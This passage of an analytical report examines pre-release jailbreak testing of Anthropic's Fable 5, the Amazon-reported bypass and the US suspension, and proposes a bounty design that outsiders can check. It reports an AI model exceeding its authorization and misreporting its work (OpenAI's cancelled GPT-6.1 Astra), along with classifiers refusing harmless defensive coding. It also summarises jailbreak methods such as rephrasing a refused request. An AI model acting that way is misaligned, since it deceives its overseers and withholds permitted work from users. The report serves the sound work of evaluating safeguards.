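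| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five on another method | A working attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser, and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not specified | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
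| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No compliance with harmful single requests |

The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress against Fable 5. Within hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several steps of a malicious task in a row, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute was still working on this when Anthropic released Fable 5. It cautioned against using its time and effort to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods.

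The unnamed partner's clean result looks very different from the institute's, even though both groups tested single questions. The partner tried existing public techniques, while the institute developed an attack for this system. As in the earlier experiments with replayed attacks, resistance to old techniques poorly predicted what a skilled person could do with a new one.

These findings are more informative than the bounty's headline result. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That claim is testable, and the institute's partial success after two or three days is roughly consistent with it. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its Firefox attack to the launch version. It then spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK institute had developed in February,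 without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic was less even-handed about which system's results it counted. The launch post stated that on complex, realistic tasks it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks "on our production system". Attacking a flaw in Firefox seems complex and realistic, so the statement was apparently true only because Trajectory Labs had attacked Opus 4.8 instead of the production system. If Anthropic counts 1,000 hours on Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's favour, it can't reasonably leave out a jailbreak of the same model.

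Anthropic's later *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a larger figure, "thousands of hours in total". That total combines work by the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams, so it is not a bounty result.

### Jailbreak claims after the launch

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator soon posted examples of what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that its main safeguards are separate from the model, so getting the model to stop refusing does not switch them off. Anthropic had examined his examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous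 material.

Anthropic's reply is plausible, since a user who triggers a classifier may be reading an answer from Opus 4.8. But the company was judging a claim against its own product, using logs that outsiders cannot see. A neutral adjudicator with access to the logs could have determined which model produced each answer.

0DIN, a company that runs its own bounty for jailbreaks, claimed that 11 techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. It called this a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing. 0DIN sells AI security services and advertised them beside the claim, so it gains from alarming numbers. The count also leaves out what each technique extracted, so a jailbreak that gets a model to swear could count as much as one that gets it to write ransomware.

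### Amazon's report and the suspension

The jailbreak that mattered most politically came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. In the days after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers testing the model found a way to get information that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

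On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national, including those living in the US or working at Anthropic, access to the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

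The government never published a technical case, and Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern. *Fix this code* (ITWeb Brainstorm, 2026) reports that the letter raised the possibility that military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China could use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public explanation. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted reluctantly.

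Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with the company.

The suspension is weak evidence of how bad the jailbreak was, because officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic, including a months-long dispute over military use of its models. According to the Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list for access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

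### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she was apparently the only outside expert to have read the report. The researchers had given several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, but did related work when asked differently. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

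Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. She argues that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests and that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. Trying to remove this ability would make the model worse at defence, and attackers could turn to foreign models that US export controls don't reach. She and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls.

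Her experience makes her a strong witness, but Anthropic chose her, and no other outsider could check her account against the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, calls the technique a bypass and acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same work on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

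Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what the bypass had extracted, which other models could match. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos, so the government seems to have been considering what more a broader bypass might expose. Neither Anthropic's comparison nor Moussouris's review could rule out that risk. But Amazon's report, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, contains no evidence that anyone had achieved a broader bypass.

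The UK institute's jailbreak looks more worrying than Amazon's because it got answers to openly offensive questions and had begun to work on longer tasks. Anthropic published the institute's finding on the day of release, three days before the government acted on one that appears to have been milder.

### What had Anthropic promised?

Suppose the museum announces that nobody has found a phrase that makes its chatbot reveal every quiz answer. The next day a visitor gets the dinosaur answer with an innocent-sounding question. The announcement is still true, but a parent who took it to mean the quiz answers were safe would feel misled. The museum could reply that the answer is printed on a sign beside the skeleton.

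Anthropic had acknowledged this limit in its launch post, where it called completely preventing universal jailbreaks "likely impossible" and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. The June statement added that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. Given these statements, the bounty result was not a promise that Fable 5 had no jailbreaks.

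But Anthropic also made broader claims. The launch post called Fable 5 a model "we've made safe for general use", and the system card described the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Amazon's researchers got past them within about two days of the release. Whether this contradicts the system card depends on whether they broke a safeguard or only reached something it didn't really need to block.

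Anthropic argues for the second reading. It deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor. That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's finding, unless Anthropic considers all the institute's questions low-risk.

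The margin is a sensible design, but Anthropic explained it in this detail only after the dispute. The system card said the classifiers were meant to stop potentially harmful offensive uses, including activities that could serve either attack or defence, and directed people with such needs to Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic published a much more precise list with four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, which the classifiers should always block.
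- High-risk uses that are also part of security professionals' work, such as developing exploits. The classifiers should block these until Anthropic has better ways of identifying legitimate users.
- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these, though the safety margin still catches a large share.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or repairing flaws that someone has already identified.

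By this list, most of what Amazon extracted was low-risk or benign. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. If the list had been public on 9 June, Amazon, the government and Anthropic could have argued about a written standard. When a developer writes the standard after a jailbreak, outsiders have reason to wonder whether the developer wrote it to exclude that jailbreak, even if the standard is a good one.

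### The return on 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Politico reported two days later that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way to judge jailbreaks. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

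By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic published no success rate for variations on the technique, which an attacker would try next.

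The repair also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she had warned of this, because defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid export controls of their own. If she is right that the original behaviour was harmless, the repair did little to make Fable 5 safer.

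The new classifier also made the product sold from 1 July slightly different from the one Anthropic had launched. The 1,000 hours of bounty testing were therefore evidence about a different model with an earlier set of safeguards. They were still relevant because Anthropic had made the safeguards stricter, but they would not have revealed any new weakness in the classifier.

On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although expert researchers were still looking. This was the developer's own report, and the public had been able to attack the product for less than four days, so it is weak evidence about what attackers could do with months of access. It also doesn't establish whether the UK institute later turned its partial success into a universal jailbreak. By 1 September Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1, with its own *System Card* (Anthropic,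 2026), so later results may be about yet another system.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies with access to Mythos. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

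To place a jailbreak on the scale, an assessor scores it on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
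| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is informational, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if the jailbreak revealed a dangerous unknown flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

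Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken an AI model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

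This is a sensible way to measure added danger, and it would have focused the argument in June. According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak added little or no capability, and the government could have tested that by giving the same code to a few other models.

The scale is much less suited to judging product integrity. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaking Fable 5 would give attackers no additional capability. Even a universal jailbreak would then be rated informational, although the safeguard Anthropic had advertised would have failed completely. A developer's claim of "no jailbreaks above CJS-1" could therefore reflect strong safeguards or the capabilities attackers can already get from competitors' models.

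The rule against lowering a level also offers limited protection. It stops a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but a lenient assessor can keep the minimum level low by giving low scores on questions that require judgment, such as whether an output would speed up an expert or whether two attacks count as different tasks. The draft does not assign the scoring to an outside body. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to guide its own response, including immediate work on mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, and has asked other companies, researchers and governments for comments.

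Having different people independently score the same jailbreaks would show how much the level depends on the assessor. Anthropic's draft includes worked examples but no such test. It also leaves open how severe a jailbreak must be before a government may take a product off the market, which is the question that caused the trouble in June.

### The reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks. It also announced a team to watch its main channels for such reports around the clock. Neither of its two announcements of the programme mentions a reward, a deadline for answering reports or rules on publication. The programme is therefore a way to report flaws rather than a bounty, unless Anthropic pays for findings on terms it has not announced.

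The programme does fill two gaps left by the bounty before release. It tests Fable 5 itself, whereas the bounty tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and researchers can attack the product through the same interfaces as customers, including the programming access that bounty testers lacked. It also gives researchers like Amazon's a dedicated place to send a finding, though that might not have changed events in June, because Amazon did tell Anthropic and the matter still reached the White House.

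The government may now receive jailbreak reports in a more orderly way. Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and give them earlier access to new models and safeguards before release. Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant, so a researcher who disagrees would have the same reason as before to take the finding elsewhere.

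## How to design a pre-release bounty that outsiders can check

Developers and contest organisers have already tried most parts of a bounty that outsiders could check, but in separate programmes. Patrick Levermore drafted an early design for the think tank Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, when only Twitter and OpenAI had paid the public to look for harmful behaviour in AI systems. The think tank's *AI Safety Bounties* recommends three formats, in this order of preference.

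| Format | What wins a prize | Access | Top prize | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body sets the test | Showing a dangerous capability that earlier testers had missed | Public | $1 million | $500,000 and four months of staff time |
| The developer appoints a panel of judges | Convincing the panel that a problem deserves work | Public | $10,000 | $50,000 and six weeks of staff time |
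| Trusted testers attack a private system | Either of the above | Invited testers, with extra tools or information | $100,000 | $260,000 and four to six months of staff time |

Only the trusted-tester format was meant for possible use before release. Anthropic's invited trials were the closest to that format, but Anthropic ran and judged them itself. The 2024 DEF CON contest used a panel. In the contest Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, people outside the developers set the tasks and settled disputes. No jailbreak bounty from Anthropic or OpenAI has offered close to $1 million.

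Levermore drew partly on OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which attracted 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI anything valuable, and blamed the contest's design. In future, the researcher would ask each entrant for a set of examples that pointed to one specific problem. The DEF CON organisers adopted much the same rule two years later. People who had run other AI prizes told Levermore that precise criteria attract more talented entrants than subjective criteria do.

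Levermore also worried that bounties could reduce what the public learns, because people who would have posted a jailbreak online might instead sell it to the developer and keep quiet. Levermore therefore wanted judges to publish submissions by default and to explain in public why they were withholding any dangerous ones, but developers have largely ignored this advice.

The protocol below is Levermore's design plus the safeguards that later programmes turned out to need. To estimate its cost, suppose the company behind the museum's chatbot is about to release a new AI assistant. It hires 60 testers for 40 hours each at $100 an hour and sets aside $500,000 for rewards. The testers send in 300 reports, each of which takes three hours to check.

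### Publish the claim, then freeze the product

The developer starts by publishing a claim and what would refute it. In this design, the claim is that no single jailbreak gets detailed answers to six or more of ten prohibited questions. The questions stay secret, but a third party receives them in advance and confirms that a malicious person would need the answers. Reviewers try each reported jailbreak ten times on every question. A question counts as answered if at least one try gets a detailed answer, because a real attacker can also try again.

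A written test prevents arguments like the one over Fable 5, when Anthropic didn't explain in detail what it considered a minor jailbreak until after Amazon had reported one. Levermore allows about a month of a researcher's time for writing such criteria. The bigger drawback for the developer is that it commits to a standard it may publicly fail.

The developer then freezes the product and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the product's files that changes if even one character in them changes. The hash has to cover the model, the classifiers and their thresholds, and the developer's standing instructions, since a change to any of these could weaken the safeguards. Customers cannot calculate the hash because the product runs on the developer's computers, so an auditor with access to those computers has to recalculate it and compare it with the published one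 at launch, and again later without warning.

Freezing the product from the start of testing until release stops a developer from testing one system and selling another. A freeze would have exposed the main weakness of the Fable 5 result, which is that it came mostly from attacks on a different model, Opus 4.8. But it also means the developer cannot improve the product during testing.

### Choose the testers and pay for their time

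An unreleased model may be dangerous or commercially valuable, so someone has to vet the testers. Levermore proposed inviting about 20 testers for a week. Applicants would complete practical tasks and pass a background check covering criminal records and past leaks of confidential information. They would then sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on the organisers' terminals. The 60 testers in the example could work remotely if the model stayed on the developer's servers and the third party recorded every session.

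Vetting reduces the risk of leaks but could exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds, like the lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's first platform. The third party should therefore choose testers by a practical trial and include speakers of each language the claim covers. Testers also need at least the access customers will have, including the programming access Anthropic's bounty testers lacked.

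The non-disclosure agreement should cover the attacks and any dangerous answers, but leave testers free to publish the type, severity and date of a finding and to say that they disagree with the result. The contract also needs a safe harbour, so that testers do not risk losing their accounts for work the developer hired them to do.

Paying testers by the hour costs $240,000 for 2,400 hours of attacks. Without hourly pay, a clean result could mean that skilled people stayed away because they thought they were unlikely to earn a reward. The odds are poor in ordinary bounties. According to Levermore, fewer than 1% of accounts registered on HackerOne had ever earned a cash prize. Testers paid by the hour can still fill 40 hours with feeble attempts, but the session records help to catch this, and the rewards give testers a reason to do better.

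### Put the money and the judging in other hands

The third party holds the $500,000 from the start and pays rewards from it when an adjudicator accepts a report. In this example, a jailbreak that refutes the claim earns $25,000 and a narrower flaw earns $2,000. The developer can't refuse or delay payment, but the money is tied up for several months and the third party will charge a fee.

Any money left over should pay for a bounty after release. If it went back to the developer, the developer would save $25,000 each time the adjudicator rejected a serious report, and would have a reason to press for rejections.

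The adjudicator should be independent of the developer and earn a fixed fee whatever the outcome. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that assessors should disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, and that a firm that helped design the safeguards may not judge them objectively. Desai runs a company that sells assessments, so she has an interest in strict requirements, but an adjudicator could easily have the conflicts she describes. The developer can give evidence about a report but should have no vote on it. A tester who loses should be able to appeal.

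Checking 300 reports takes 900 hours, which costs $90,000 at $100 an hour and would keep six reviewers busy for nearly four weeks. Two reviewers should separately score some of the same reports and publish how often they disagreed. If they often disagree about what counts as a detailed answer, nobody should put much trust in a count of jailbreaks.

### Plant flaws, then repair the real ones

The developer measures how thorough the search is by planting ten flaws before testing starts and giving the third party a sealed list of them. The flaws should be about as hard to find as a serious jailbreak. In the example, the testers find eight of them.

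The planted flaws are expensive. Testers cannot tell them from real ones, so the developer must pay the same $25,000 for each one found, and the eight finds use up $200,000 of the reward money. The developer must also remove all ten before release, including the two that nobody found. The third party then confirms that the attacks on them fail and that the developer made no other changes except repairs.

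Suppose the adjudicator rejects 190 of the 300 reports and marks 70 as duplicates. The other 40 each describe a different flaw, of which eight were planted and 32 are real. One of the real flaws is a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to seven of the ten questions, so it refutes the developer's claim. The other 31 real flaws are narrower.

The developer repairs the serious jailbreak, which creates a new version with a new hash. Ten testers then attack that version for 20 hours each, at a cost of $20,000. The group should include the person who found the jailbreak and some people who have never seen it. They should try variations as well as the original, because the repair might block only the wording in the report. The third party also measures how often the new version refuses harmless requests.

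### Write the release rule in advance

A developer that has announced a launch date will be tempted to decide that a late finding is not so serious. To guard against this, it publishes its conditions for release before testing starts. In the example there are three:

- No known flaw refutes the claim for the version going on sale.
- The adjudicator has dealt with every report.
- The testers have found at least seven of the ten planted flaws.

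A developer that misses the last condition has to pay for more testing. Seven out of ten is a fairly rough standard, because a team that could find only half of such flaws would still reach it about 17% of the time. The rule should also limit the number of retests and require the developer to publish all of them, because a developer that could keep repeating a short retest would eventually get a clean one.

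OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that test results can stop a release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the company called off the launch after the model missed its safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one.

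These results came from OpenAI's own testing rather than a bounty. A jailbreak bounty might well have missed the problems, since a model can exceed its instructions or misreport its work without anyone attacking it. A bounty could cover such behaviour if the developer made a claim about it, for example that the assistant never deletes files outside its assigned folder.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept a commercial loss, especially as its developer conference was about to begin. Outsiders learned much less about the standard itself. The Wall Street Journal reported the news, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Jain's explanation included no scores or thresholds, so readers could not tell how badly the model had failed or whether earlier models had passed the same tests.

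### Publish the results, then keep testing

The developer announces the programme before it starts and names a date for publishing the results. It has to publish on that date even if it has cancelled the product. This prevents the developer from running several private bounties and mentioning only the best one.

The published results should include the number of testers, their hours, the reports received and rejected, the flaws by type and severity, the repairs, and any claims the developer withdrew instead of fixing a flaw. The adjudicator decides which details are too dangerous to publish and explains each decision. Publishing these results may lose the developer some customers to competitors that publish nothing.

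Testing continues after release because the product will change and the public will soon spend far more time on it than 60 people could. The rewards in the example come to $287,000, which leaves $213,000 for a continuing bounty. The developer also has to keep paying people to check reports. Levermore recommends reviewing each year whether progress in AI has made public testing more dangerous and how much access testers can safely have.

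### What the example would cost and what it would show

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' time | 60 × 40 hours × $100 | $240,000 |
| Checking reports | 300 × 3 hours × $100 | $90,000 |
| Rewards for planted flaws | 8 × $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Reward for the serious jailbreak | 1 × $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Rewards for narrower flaws | 31 × $2,000 | $62,000 |
| Retest | 10 × 20 hours × $100 | $20,000 |
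| Total | | $637,000 |

The developer would need $850,000 at the start, since it could not know how much of the reward money testers would earn. Vetting, the auditor, the third party's fees and the developer's own staff would cost extra. Testers would receive about $210 an hour on average, compared with about $20 in Anthropic's prototype bounty. A small company could not afford this, but it could run a smaller programme and make a more modest claim.

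These results would justify a public statement along the following lines:

> Sixty paid outside testers spent 2,400 hours attacking version 3.1 of the assistant. They found 31 narrow flaws and one jailbreak that got detailed answers to seven of ten prohibited questions, which refuted the developer's claim that no jailbreak could get answers to six. The developer repaired the jailbreak and 24 of the narrow flaws. Ten testers then attacked the repaired version, 3.2, for 200 hours and found no jailbreak that got answers to six questions. The full results list the seven remaining flaws by type and severity. The developer had planted ten flaws in version 3.1 to check how thorough the search was. Testers found eight, so they may also have missed real flaws. The retest was much shorter and could easily have missed a new one. The testing covered attempts in English and Spanish to obtain prohibited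 answers. It did not cover bias, false statements or instructions hidden in documents. An outside auditor has confirmed that version 3.2 is the version on sale.

Testers broke the version on which they spent most of the 2,600 hours. A marketing department would probably prefer to describe version 3.2 as having "2,600 hours of independent testing and no known universal jailbreak", which would also be true but would omit that break.

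The warning about missed flaws is necessary. Testers found eight of the ten planted flaws, so a real flaw of similar difficulty had about a 20% chance of surviving the first round, and possibly as much as 56%. The 200-hour retest was far weaker. Finding eight of ten flaws in 2,400 hours implies that each took about 1,500 hours to find on average, so an equally hard-to-find new flaw would have about an 87% chance of surviving the retest. Repeating the whole search on version 3.2 would be much more convincing, but the testers' time alone would cost another $240,000.

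### What different people need to see

A statement of this length is enough for most members of the public, as long as someone independent has checked it. They need to know what the developer claimed, whether the claim held, which problems remain, and whether the product on sale is the one that testers attacked, but they do not need the jailbreak itself.

Business customers need more information because they have to decide whether the test covered their own use. Desai says an executive should ask who did any outside assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. If the museum planned to connect the assistant to its email, it would learn little about the risk of prompt injection from a test of prohibited questions. It would also want to know how often the assistant refuses harmless requests, and to hear about new versions and serious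 flaws discovered later. The developer could share details of the seven remaining flaws in confidence so that customers could work around them.

Regulators should be able to see everything, including the secret questions, the working jailbreaks, the session records and the list of planted flaws. The rejected reports matter most, because a biased or careless adjudicator would be hard to detect from the accepted ones. A regulator could draw 30 of the 190 rejected reports at random and have its own experts rejudge them. If the experts agreed with every rejection, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of the 190 rejections were wrong.

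### The auditors promised in the White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 will soon have outside auditors who could do some of this checking. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

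Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the external auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve a weak safeguard that worked as designed. A published claim and success test would give the auditor a firmer standard. The auditor could also compare the hashes, confirm that the developer had removed the planted flaws, and check the public statement against the records.

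The accord does not require companies to run a bounty, and it sends auditors' reports to the board rather than the public. Desai points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to each hire an external auditor by 31 December. They must also have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a customer who hears in January that a company has an auditor won't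 know from that whether the auditor has checked anything.

### External evaluators under the EU Code

The European Union has more detailed requirements for outside testing. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter on the most capable general-purpose AI models, which EU law treats as a possible source of "systemic risk". Developers can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

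Under the July 2025 text, a developer that signs the Code must test its model internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. Independent testing is not required if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions, or if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

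A bounty would not automatically meet this requirement, because evaluators need substantial expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, and proper information security. Many good bounty hunters would not qualify on their own, but an expert organisation that managed the bounty might. The Code also treats 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. Levermore's one-week sprint would fall well short of that, while the 60 testers in the example could meet it by working ten hours a week for four weeks.

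*Code of Practice for GPAI* forbids developers to store or analyse what external evaluators type, or the model's replies, without the evaluators' express permission. A bounty meant to count as external evaluation would therefore need each tester's consent to session records, and it would be better for the third party to keep them. The developer would then see only the reports, and could not quietly adjust its safeguards to what the testers were currently trying.

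The Code lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release. Developers must also give some independent evaluators free access at that stage, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when publishing their findings. A developer can delay publication for no more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. It is unclear whether ordinary bounty hunters count as independent evaluators. If they do, the indefinite ban on disclosure in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty would be hard to reconcile with the limit on delaying publication.

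The Code also supports a release rule. Developers must define in advance which risks they will accept, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. By the time a model goes on the market, they must normally give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and explains whether outside evaluators influenced it. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change.

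Developers still choose their own criteria under the Code, and they do not need the AI Office's approval before launching a model. But a regulator that receives this report can compare the developer's public statement with the evidence behind it, which nobody outside the company could do for most of the bounties run so far.

### Leaks, delay and other objections

A bounty for dangerous capabilities could help spread them. A tester might leak part of the unreleased model, or learn something that would help build a weapon. In 2023, Levermore considered trial programmes fairly low-risk but was not confident that bounties would stay worthwhile as AI became more capable. Alex Rice of HackerOne replied that well-resourced criminals would find dangerous flaws anyway, so it was better for well-intentioned people to find them first. His argument is less persuasive for flaws in AI models than for software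 bugs, which are easier to fix.

Developers can reduce the danger by testing with harmless stand-ins. For example, testers could try to extract an invented recipe that the developer protects with the same classifiers as real weapons information. This would show less about whether the model's real answers would help an attacker. For the most dangerous subjects, a small team with government security clearance is probably a better choice than 60 bounty hunters, even though it would find fewer kinds of flaw.

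A bounty can seriously delay a release. Four weeks of testing, one more to finish checking the reports, two of repairs and one of retesting would take about eight weeks. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a new version within 12 weeks of its launch, so at that pace a model would spend much of its useful life waiting for release. The developer could save some time by running the bounty alongside its own final tests. It could also reserve the full protocol for major releases and use a shorter retest for small updates. If that is still too slow, the developer can release the product without the bounty and refrain from citing one.

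Testers may also go easy on the developer. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Levermore that avoiding bad incentives was one of the biggest advantages of bounties over other kinds of testing, since salaried testers may hesitate to embarrass their employer. Hourly pay brings back some of this problem, because testers will want another invitation. It helps if the third party chooses the testers, replaces some each time and lets them disagree in public. The third party and the adjudicator may want repeat business too, so a developer should not be able to appoint the same ones indefinitely. These measures don't make anyone fully independent while the developer pays for everything. A fund financed by several developers or by a government would be better, though nobody has set one up for this purpose.

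The protocol is least able to prevent a developer from using a bounty as publicity. A company could follow every step and still choose a claim so narrow that no customer should care about it. Twitter, for instance, ran a real contest on a feature it was already abandoning. The release rule makes a cosmetic bounty riskier because testers may find something that stops the launch, but this risk is small when the claim is trivial. Outsiders therefore need to judge the claim before the result. Publishing the claim before testing begins gives them time to object, and a developer that ignored reasonable objections would struggle to present the result as proof of integrity.

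Spending $637,000 elsewhere might do more good. Levermore lists the time of project managers and safety staff among the most significant costs of a bounty. A developer that knows of serious unrepaired flaws should spend the money on fixing those first.
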